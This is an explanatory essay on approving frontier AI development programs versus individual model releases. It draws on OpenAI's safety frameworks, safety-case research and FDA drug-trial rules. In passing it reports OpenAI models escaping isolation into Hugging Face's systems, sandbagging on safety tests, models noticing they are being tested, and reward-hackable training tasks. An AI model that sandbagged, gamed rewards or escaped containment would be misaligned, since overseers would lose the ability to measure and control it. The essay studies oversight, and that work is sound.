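# Approving an AI Development Program versus Approving Each Model Release

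## What can be approved: a release, a training run, a program or a company

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, and only a handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them. Before such a model reaches the public, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. Usually the approver decides whether the company may release one finished model, and on what terms, which is called release-level approval. A development program is a planned series of training runs, tests and uses of models, usually spanning several models. Program-level approval is permission, granted in advance, to carry out such a program on conditions that each step must meet. How sensible either approach is depends a good deal on what the approver can know when making the decision, and that depends on how these models are developed.

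### How developers build and use a frontier model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a large neural network predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text from nearly the entire internet. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the errors. Post-training comes next and includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the network on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

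Post-training has grown in importance relative to pretraining. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that pretraining was once generally thought to use about 99 percent of the computing power, or compute, that goes into a model. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, industry observers estimated post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An approver who looks only at the size of the pretraining run can therefore miss the source of a model's new abilities.

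A training run is one continuous process of training a model, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Runs routinely fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint. The developer can also test checkpoints before training has finished.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, the company contains the model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff and systems, and at this stage OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior closely. A model that writes the company's code is in internal deployment even if no customer ever sees it. A model's abilities can also change after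 release, because developers keep updating it and connecting it to new tools, and because a reasoning model does better on many tasks when it is given longer to think.

### The four units

An approver can attach permission to a release, a training run, a program or a whole company.

The evidence is best at release, when people can test the finished model, attack it and look at how it behaved in internal use. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a procedure in which staff write one report on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and another on the safeguards. An internal group reviews both before leadership decides on deployment. The drawback is that approval comes late, when the company may already have been using the model for some time.

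Before a training run there is no model to test, so the approver has to rely on earlier models, smaller trial runs and forecasts. Forecasts for pretraining were once fairly good. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the resources that go into it, roughly predicted what a given run would yield. Once the run is under way, checkpoints add direct evidence. OpenAI made a decision about training runs in August 2026, well before any question of release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold pending smaller-scale training and tests.

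Someone approving a program has the same evidence about its first step as for any training run, and less about each later step. The approver can closely examine the plan, which sets out the models, methods, abilities and uses the permission covers (its approved scope), what the developer must show at each step before starting the next, and which events suspend the permission (its stop conditions). The approver is mostly judging rules for responding to facts that nobody knows yet.

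When the unit of approval is a company, the evidence covers its security, staff vetting, internal checks and record. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some serious risks can be found only by examining the organization. No test of a model would reveal that a rival state could steal a powerful algorithmic secret, or that an insider could sabotage safety-critical systems. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drugs rarely change that way after they ship, so drug regulation works product by product.

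The individual model may also not remain a usable unit of approval. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to research on continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing after deployment, so there may be no finished object to approve. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that danger can come from a combination of models. For example, a highly capable agent without dangerous biological data and a weak model that has such data may be more dangerous together than either is alone. Both arguments favor approving larger units, but the larger the unit, the less the approver knows about any particular model inside it, and neither paper solves that problem.

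### What, when and by whom

What someone approves, when they approve it and who they are can all vary independently, though people often conflate them. A regulator that clears a single training run acts early and from outside the company, but it has approved only that run. A company's board can approve a whole program, such as a three-year series of runs, without anyone outside the company knowing.

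Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company approves its own work: a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Outside evaluation can inform an approval, but it counts as one only if the evaluator has the power to refuse.

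It can be unclear who approves, even when everyone agrees on the unit of approval. A US executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review that gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before the company shares it with trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026). The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public access. Later that month OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) claims that OpenAI acted out of fear of being treated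 like Anthropic, but this is an inference, and the think tank is a sharp critic of the administration. Still, a company that holds back a launch until the government agrees is in practice seeking release-level approval from a regulator, whatever the order says. The government settled the details of its framework in August, but had not published them when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. In October, Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, still listed the range of models the framework covers among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

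A commitment is a company's promise about what it will do, a report describes what it has done or found, and an approval is a decision by someone who could have said no. The same document, such as a safety case, can be used for any of the three.

### Safety cases and capability thresholds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

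Their worked sketch, which they offer as an illustration and not as a sound case, concerns a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per year. The developer makes an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. To support it, the developer lists specific dangerous abilities, shows by testing that the model lacks each, and adds reports from outside experts who attacked the system. The case covers only a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and a limited amount of further training. Beyond those margins, the developer must write a new case.

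That limit applies to a single system. If a developer runs ten systems that each barely meet it, the yearly chance that at least one causes such an event could be as high as 10 × 10⁻⁷, or one in a million. Someone approving a program would have to set a limit for the whole series and divide it among the steps, or accept a total risk that grows with each release.

The legal effect of a safety case depends on the powers of whoever receives it. Buhl and colleagues describe a regime in which developers must submit safety cases but the regulator cannot block anything, so the case serves as a report. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before granting a license, so the case becomes the basis for approval.

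A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's framework has two. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not the company means to deploy it. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. At Critical, the decision about whether safeguards are adequate has to come before release. A developer can also use thresholds in a safety case, for example by arguing that a model falls below all of them. Buhl and colleagues insist that the developer must then justify the thresholds too, and explain why a model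 just below them is safe enough.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize how AI researchers have adopted the safety case. In established practice, they write, engineers start a safety case at the design stage and continue it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs after development, and argue that a model is safe to deploy because testers found nothing dangerous. By comparison, an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing it by firing birds at it is one step among many. Equivalent steps in AI would include changing the pretraining data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or assessing the hazards of a new architecture before building it.

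The criticism is fair as a description, and Buhl and colleagues say they use deployment as their main example, but it is less clear whether the remedy is available. An aircraft engineer can trace an engine's properties to design choices, whereas the capabilities of AI systems are, in the words of *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), "discovered after training". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes training in its definition of safety cases, but judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build full ones for models much more advanced than those of the time. OpenAI has since moved toward the critics on timing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it calls true safety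 cases an aspiration. Program-level approval needs something close to a safety case that covers a system's whole life, which the industry is still learning to write.

### Hard cases

The test for program-level approval is whether the permission reaches beyond the next run, to models that do not exist yet.

A license to train one model approves a single training run rather than a program, because the next run would need a new license. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path on which companies first notify the government of planned frontier runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need a regulator's approval for particular runs, much as rocket launches do. Like approval of a program, this approval would come before the model exists.

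*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) comes closer to program-level approval. It proposes requiring the technical teams of a single large project to make a safety case to the project's board before passing each preset threshold. But if the board decides afresh at every threshold, it is giving separate approvals. Program-level approval would require the board to say in advance that work meeting stated conditions may continue.

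One risk analysis may cover several similar models. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, assessments of a model draw partly on insights from other models already deployed, but the approval still concerns one model. If a regulator accepted a single analysis for three finished models, it would be making three release decisions at once. The permission would begin to work like approval of a program only if the same analysis also cleared a fourth model that had not yet been trained.

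A license to operate as a developer applies to a company. It is easily confused with the rule that determines which companies a law covers, but such a rule doesn't license anyone. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any firm that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and they take no position on what duties should follow. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and almost certainly would have missed o1-mini. A self-regulatory organization proposed in Lawfare would bind every frontier developer to common rules, but would not necessarily approve their plans. Even an operating license that a regulator could revoke would be program-level approval only if it specified the work it permitted.

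The last thing that could be approved is a company policy that binds all future models, such as OpenAI's framework or the responsible scaling policies that other developers have adopted. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, finds that these policies share conditions for halting development and schedules for testing during training, before deployment and after it. A program-level approval would use much of the same content. By itself, though, a policy only commits the company to certain actions if a model turns out to be dangerous, and it need not authorize any particular series of runs. When the company's leaders clear a series of runs under such a policy, they give program-level approval, but only to themselves. They may never have to show anyone else that the policy is good enough. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 case for federal rules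 by the advocacy group ARI, says that no law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks of frontier development.

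## Approving one model at a time

Companies that approve each release generally follow the same steps. Staff test the model, compare the results with thresholds they set earlier, add safeguards where a threshold requires them, ask senior people to sign off, and publish their findings. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company approves its own models, is a useful example because in 2026 the company had to use the framework's strictest provisions for the first time.

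### How OpenAI clears a model for release

OpenAI must first choose which dangers to test for. It calls a harm severe if thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic cost would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff track a danger if they can describe a plausible way it could lead to severe harm and can measure the model ability that would enable it. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to undo. Three areas meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds.

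| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
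| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher would have in 2024 | Automates AI research fully, either as a superhuman research agent or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |

Staff test for these abilities during development and again before release. They try to draw out everything the model can do, as do the other developers whose policies METR surveyed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Sandbagging, when a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use, can make this difficult. OpenAI requires testers to either find a way around it or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the reports, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

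The requirements for a model rated High depend on the area. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. In cybersecurity, it must do both, and it also needs safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before its own staff use the model on a large scale. In AI self-improvement, it must only secure the model against theft. The framework mentions a further report on misalignment as a possible response if the model can also carry out long tasks on its own. Apart from that, a model as useful as giving every researcher an extra engineer could start work on its successor with little additional review.

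At the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text left that standard to be defined later. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the framework still lacked the standard when OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in September 2026. By then the company had restarted its largest training run. OpenAI listed safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the weights, but the campaign calls these improvised.

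It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its own rule, because the wording doesn't settle whether a list of safeguards for one model counts as specifying a standard. The bigger problem is the timing, since people who write a safety standard while their company's most important model is waiting for it have a strong reason to write one that the model can meet. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI has conceded that the original framework, which it wrote largely in December 2023, is obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

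After the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership or the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can still hold back a release. The committee kept this power when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice. He said that on many other occasions a model was delayed because the committee asked questions and requested data, and he reported no pushback when it used its authority.

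The committee can delay a model and has done so, but it is hard to tell how strict the committee is because the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A delay could be a week spent waiting for a missing table or three months spent rebuilding a safeguard. Not For Private Gain adds that the committee's members are all part-time, that there is no public evidence they have dedicated staff, and that Kolter is the only director of the nonprofit who does not also sit on the company's board.

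The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes OpenAI's last steps before releasing a model. OpenAI runs automated attacks on its most advanced models to recheck how well they hold up, and brings in outside testers for the most capable ones. It then publishes the performance and safety results in a system card, the public document that accompanies a model. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users who are misusing the model, which they can sometimes spot only by comparing activity across several accounts.

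### Moving the decision earlier

A company can follow all these steps and still use a model internally for months before anyone has to approve it. One remedy is to require separate permission for each model, before training starts and again at later points.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes in detail how a regulator could approve each model. The proposal follows the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft types. It applies to a firm once the firm plans to train a model using more compute than a set, very high threshold. Salvador doubts that compute alone can separate the safe models from the rest, and o1-mini supports that doubt because it is a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones.

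The firm may not start training a model without a training authorization. In its application, the firm describes the model and the timetable and estimates how the model's capabilities will grow during training. The regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.

The regulator then monitors the training run. Salvador recommends estimating the model's capabilities at checkpoints to learn how predictable and manageable its progress is. Suppose a firm forecasts that its model will solve 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks at the halfway point, and it solves 45 percent. The firm and the regulator agreed on security measures for a weaker model, and the forecast for the second half of the run is no longer reliable. For the forecast to work as a condition of the authorization, the regulator would have to set a maximum gap in advance and require the firm to pause training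 if the gap exceeds it, until both have reviewed the safeguards. If the regulator only records the gap, the firm can keep training while they discuss it.

During training, the regulator and the firm also draw up a certification basis. The regulator lists the requirements the model must meet before the firm may deploy it, and the firm plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one. Agreeing on these before training ends makes it harder for the firm to choose tests it already knows the model will pass. After training, the firm runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results. If they satisfy every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions for legal deployment, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

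Salvador acknowledges that it may not yet be possible to write a list of requirements complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready, or to design a reliable experiment for each requirement. An aircraft inspector knows roughly what can go wrong with a wing, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model, so a regulator could follow the whole procedure correctly and still certify a dangerous model.

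OpenAI introduced something similar for its own decisions in September 2026, without a regulator. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes its guidelines for training safety cases in detail. Staff must write a safety case before they start or continue a frontier reinforcement learning run, covering the training itself, the containment of the model and the monitoring. For the training part, for example, AI agents look for and repair tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. Staff also track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested and changes its behavior.

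Another staff member then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. Both go to a group of senior leaders that includes the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

Giving each leader a veto helps most if the leaders make different mistakes. Suppose each of three leaders would overlook a fatal flaw 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three overlook it about 3 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If they all rely on the same summary, the figure could stay near 30 percent. The dissenting report helps because it gives them a second source, written by someone whose job was to disagree with the first.

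The permission can also lapse. If anyone finds a problem that might undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI's rules require it to immediately begin a prepared plan to suspend all the affected runs. A priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time pauses the run automatically. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and safety counts in performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them and expected to revise them within weeks.

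A dissenting report is less useful if its writer doesn't feel free to dissent. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to its oversight bodies. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the safety-case program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that OpenAI's handling of the firings has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny wrongdoing, and their account is one side of a dispute. They also write that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are right, one of the three parts of every training safety case is weakening as models become more capable.

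In November OpenAI described two more gates, one between research and staff use and one between staff use and release. At each gate, OpenAI reviews the safety of both the model and its safeguards. After the first gate, the model leaves the sandbox and staff use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. Before allowing this access, staff test the model for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction, and replay records of real coding work to see how it tends to behave. They also install the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have.

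Each new model has to start again at the first gate, in Salvador's scheme as in OpenAI's.

### What the approver gains from having a model

The best argument for approving one model at a time is that the evidence is about a model that exists. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI decided on August 7, 2026, that its model Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, and it began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI then ran more tests, and by September 1 it was ready to say that Astra had crossed the threshold. A forecast made before training might have raised the same suspicion, but only tests on Astra could confirm it or rule it out.

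Approving a single model also leaves the approver free to change the rules for the next one. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company introduced a compulsory alignment test for Astra before its wider use by staff. OpenAI could add that test without revising any earlier promise about what Astra would have to pass. If a regulator had approved a three-year program on the old conditions, the developer might reasonably have objected to a new condition halfway through.

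Evidence from a finished model still depends on the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for very long tasks, and they saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Nobody had foreseen these failures, which supports the case for examining real models. But staff found them by using the model, which carries some of the risk that the tests are supposed to rule out.

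### Harm before release

Release-level approval can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolation during a security test and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, so a review held only before release would never have examined it.

One response is to add earlier gates, as OpenAI has done, but approvers can learn less at those gates. During research, the model has not yet had the safety training and reviews it needs for release, and researchers may run it on a larger scale than any customer would. OpenAI gives the example of using 10,000 agents to attempt the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Training also generates huge numbers of actions that no person reads one by one. OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet count on alignment to prevent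 harm at this stage, so it relies on containment and monitoring. The people who approve a run are therefore mostly judging the company's ability to contain and monitor a model they don't yet know well. Monitoring also takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI put in August at roughly 20 percent of that used to run the monitored models.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may also decide not to release a model. Its staff can still use the model to write code, run experiments and train a successor, so the company gets much of the benefit without asking permission. Stricter release requirements make this option more attractive. Salvador's *Certified Safe* puts deployment without permission, including internal deployment, first among the challenges its proposal faces. It recommends better tracking of compute and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Tracking should help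 a regulator find a hidden training run. It would probably help less in showing what a company does with a model it trained legally, since running a model for staff looks much like running it for customers from outside.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to internal models. Its narrower Frontier Governance Framework, written in 2026 to comply with the law, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI can face penalties in California for failing to follow the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's broader commitment on internal use is therefore in the document that is harder to enforce. The November stage reviews fill much of the gap, but they are also OpenAI's own policy, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision at each stage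 but is not required to.

Letting a small group use the model under close monitoring, and requiring a decision before that use expands, is better than banning all internal use before approval. OpenAI's extra test for Astra worked this way, and OpenAI found the failures in its model for very long tasks through limited use by staff. The weakness is that the company decides what counts as expansion, and it can let more people in gradually without anyone calling it a new stage. Outsiders with continuing access could notice this. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed independent auditors, and the company named the first four organizations in November.

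### Frequent releases and small steps

Reviewing every model takes a lot of work, and developers now release models often. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit in autumn 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He argued in *The Atlantic* that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that the problem is more the culture than a lack of rules, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson is only one person, but few people have seen as many of these reviews from the inside.

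It is also unclear how OpenAI now divides the work. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the company had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given its duties to senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) records that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders responsible for each area of risk all report to its head of safety. The two accounts could describe the same arrangement, which might work better than the old one if the people who know most about biology or hacking also have time to write the reviews.

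OpenAI anticipated the strain in April 2025 and planned to rely on automated tests that can keep up with faster releases, checking them occasionally with deeper studies. Automation saves time, but errors can still build up over many releases. If a review stops 95 percent of the models that should be stopped, and a company puts ten such models through it, the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. That assumes the errors are independent, but when every model faces the same automated tests, a single blind spot could let all ten through. A blind spot of this sort caused OpenAI's tests to miss failures in its model for very long tasks. OpenAI learned from those failures, but that will be enough only if its staff can find and fix the gaps in their tests faster than new models arrive.

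A harder objection is that every model can pass review while the total risk grows. If reviewers asked only whether a new model was much more dangerous than the last one, the answer could be no every time, and after ten models the company would have accepted an increase in risk that it would never have approved in one step. OpenAI's thresholds partly prevent this because they use fixed baselines. Reviewers compare the help a model gives with biological weapons to what people could do using the tools of 2021, and the help it gives with AI research to OpenAI's researchers in 2024. A long series of small improvements will therefore cross a threshold eventually.

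Fixed thresholds work less well for AI self-improvement, where the gap between High and Critical is very wide. Each model in a series could take over a little more of the company's research and still be rated High. One sign of Critical is that AI produces a new generation of model in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Three months at that pace is long enough for three generations. OpenAI calls this sign a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, a research agent better than any human scientist. If testers are slow to recognize such an agent, the company could approve several more models, each under the rules, before the lagging indicator appears.

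The thresholds also apply to each model separately. A reviewer might find the seventh model in a series acceptable by itself but think that the company already has more automated research going on than it can supervise. No threshold covers that objection. OpenAI's reviewers do look back in one way, by checking alerts from internal use before a release to see whether the underlying model's behavior has changed. They could learn from this that a model is getting worse, but not how much risk the company had already accepted by approving the earlier ones.

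## How drug trials are approved in stages

OpenAI's gates between research, staff use and release resemble the much older system for approving new drugs in the United States. A company needs permission before it has finished testing a drug, because it can only learn how the drug affects people by giving it to some of them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, lets the company give the drug to a few people first and to more as the evidence improves. These permissions all concern the same drug, and the company starts again with animal tests when it develops another.

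### From the first application to the market

Before testing a drug in people, the company, called the sponsor, files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. It contains animal and manufacturing data, any earlier results in people, and a detailed plan, or protocol, for each study. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application*, the IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency orders a delay, so the FDA can permit a trial without responding. A separate ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve each study.

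One IND can cover trials that nobody had designed when it took effect. In it, the sponsor describes its plans for the coming year, including the kinds of trials, the number of patients and any serious risks it expects, and it replaces that plan every year. To add a study, the sponsor sends the FDA a new protocol and can start once the review board has approved it, without another 30-day wait. Approving an AI development program would work in much the same way, except that a drug stays the same from trial to trial, whereas an AI developer's next training run may produce a very different model.

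| Phase | Main question | People | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the body handle the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? | 20 to 80 | Several months | 52.0% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work against the disease, and what are its common short-term side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28.9% |
| 3 | Do its benefits outweigh its risks? | Several hundred to several thousand | 1 to 4 years | 57.8% |

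The success rates in the table come from 9,704 drug programs between 2011 and 2020. Of the drugs that reached a marketing application, 90.6 percent were approved, so a drug entering phase 1 had about an 8 percent chance of reaching the market (0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906). FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research and the source of the lengths above, gives undated success rates of 70, 33 and 25 to 30 percent for the three phases. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that success rates across the industry did not change in 2025. Small companies that used AI to develop their drugs had a 75 percent success rate in phase 1, well above their peers, but did no better than those peers in phase 2, and the sample was small.

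A sponsor starting phase 2 knows that the drug will probably fail and can budget for that. An AI developer usually starts a large training run expecting to use the result, so stopping is probably harder for the developer, even under identical rules.

Larger trials can detect rarer harms. If a drug seriously injures one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one injury among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 8 percent with 80 people, 26 percent with 300 and 95 percent with 3,000. Phase 1 will miss most rare effects because it is small, but its size limits how many people can suffer from them.

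At the end of phase 2, the sponsor can meet with the FDA before committing to phase 3, the most expensive trials. They discuss whether it is safe to continue and try to agree on the objectives and design of phase 3. The FDA records any agreement in its minutes and will then presume that trials run as agreed are designed well enough to support approval, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise. The meeting is optional, and the sponsor doesn't need a new license to enter phase 3. It submits its protocols and can proceed unless the FDA stops it.

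Before the sponsor can sell the drug, the FDA must actively approve it, rather than simply not object. The sponsor submits all its evidence in a marketing application, which normally includes two large controlled trials. Since 1997, the law has let the FDA accept one trial with other confirming evidence. After approval, the FDA can require further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

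The studies after approval are the weakest part. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, sponsors had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. A sponsor has less reason to hurry once it is selling the drug, and the same would be true of an AI developer once its model was in use. A regulator that needs evidence should ask for it before giving permission.

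### Agreeing on a test in advance

For some trials, a sponsor can request a special protocol assessment, which commits the FDA more firmly than meeting minutes do. The FDA reviews the protocol, usually for a phase 3 trial, and agrees in writing that the trial's design and size are adequate to support approval. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change the agreement only if the sponsor consents or if the head of the review division finds that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness, has emerged since testing began. The agreement covers only the trial's design, so approval still depends on the results.

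Amarin, the maker of the purified fish-oil drug Vascepa, had such an agreement for a trial in patients already taking statins. The trial met its goal of showing that Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, but the FDA withdrew the agreement in October 2013. Other drugs had lowered triglycerides in large trials without clearly preventing heart attacks, so the agency no longer accepted the measurement as evidence that patients would benefit. Five years later, a larger Amarin trial found 25 percent fewer serious cardiovascular events among patients taking Vascepa, although critics argued that the mineral oil in the placebo had exaggerated the difference. The FDA approved Vascepa for wider use in 2019.

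The drug probably did turn out to help, but the FDA had good reason to withdraw because the evidence behind the test had weakened. Triglycerides were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Carpenter and Ezell point out that in some fields most or all new drugs now win approval on surrogate endpoints. Tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities are stand-ins too, since a score on hacking exercises matters only if it tracks the damage the model could do in real systems. An approver who agreed to such a test for three years of models would need a similar right to withdraw, and the developer would need to know in advance what could trigger a withdrawal.

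### Surprises during a trial

The sponsor of a drug trial gives the trial's doctors a brochure of known risks. Under FDA rules, a reaction is unexpected if the brochure doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, the death of part of a patient's liver is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes. Before training a model, an AI developer could likewise write down the abilities and failures it expects, which would make it harder for staff to decide afterwards that a strange result was normal.

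If a drug may have caused a serious and unexpected reaction, the sponsor has 15 days from deciding that the case qualifies to tell the FDA and every participating doctor. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within seven days of first hearing of it. The 15-day rule also applies to worrying results in animals and to an important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction.

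The FDA can respond with a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends a running one. It may do so if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors are unqualified, if the brochure is misleading, or if the sponsor has supplied too little information to judge the risk. In phases 2 and 3, it may also stop a trial whose design clearly cannot answer the research question. Officials usually try to settle the problem with the sponsor first, but they can order a hold by telephone when patients are in immediate danger. During a hold, the sponsor may not enroll new patients, and those already in the trial should come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA says holds are rare.

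The sponsor could start the trial after 30 days of silence from the FDA, but after a hold it can resume only when the agency says so. The FDA is supposed to answer the sponsor's complete response to the hold within 30 days, but the trial stays suspended even if the agency misses that deadline. An AI regulator could usefully copy this. Routine work would go ahead without waiting for an official, but once something had gone wrong, the developer's work would stay suspended until the regulator approved it, even if the regulator was late.

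The rules for changing a protocol are also stricter for changes that could add risk than for those that remove an immediate hazard. A sponsor that wants to raise the dose above the protocol's limit, or drop a safety test, must first send the change to the FDA and get the review board's approval. If it needs to remove an immediate hazard, it can make the change at once and notify the FDA and the board afterwards.

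### Looking at the results early

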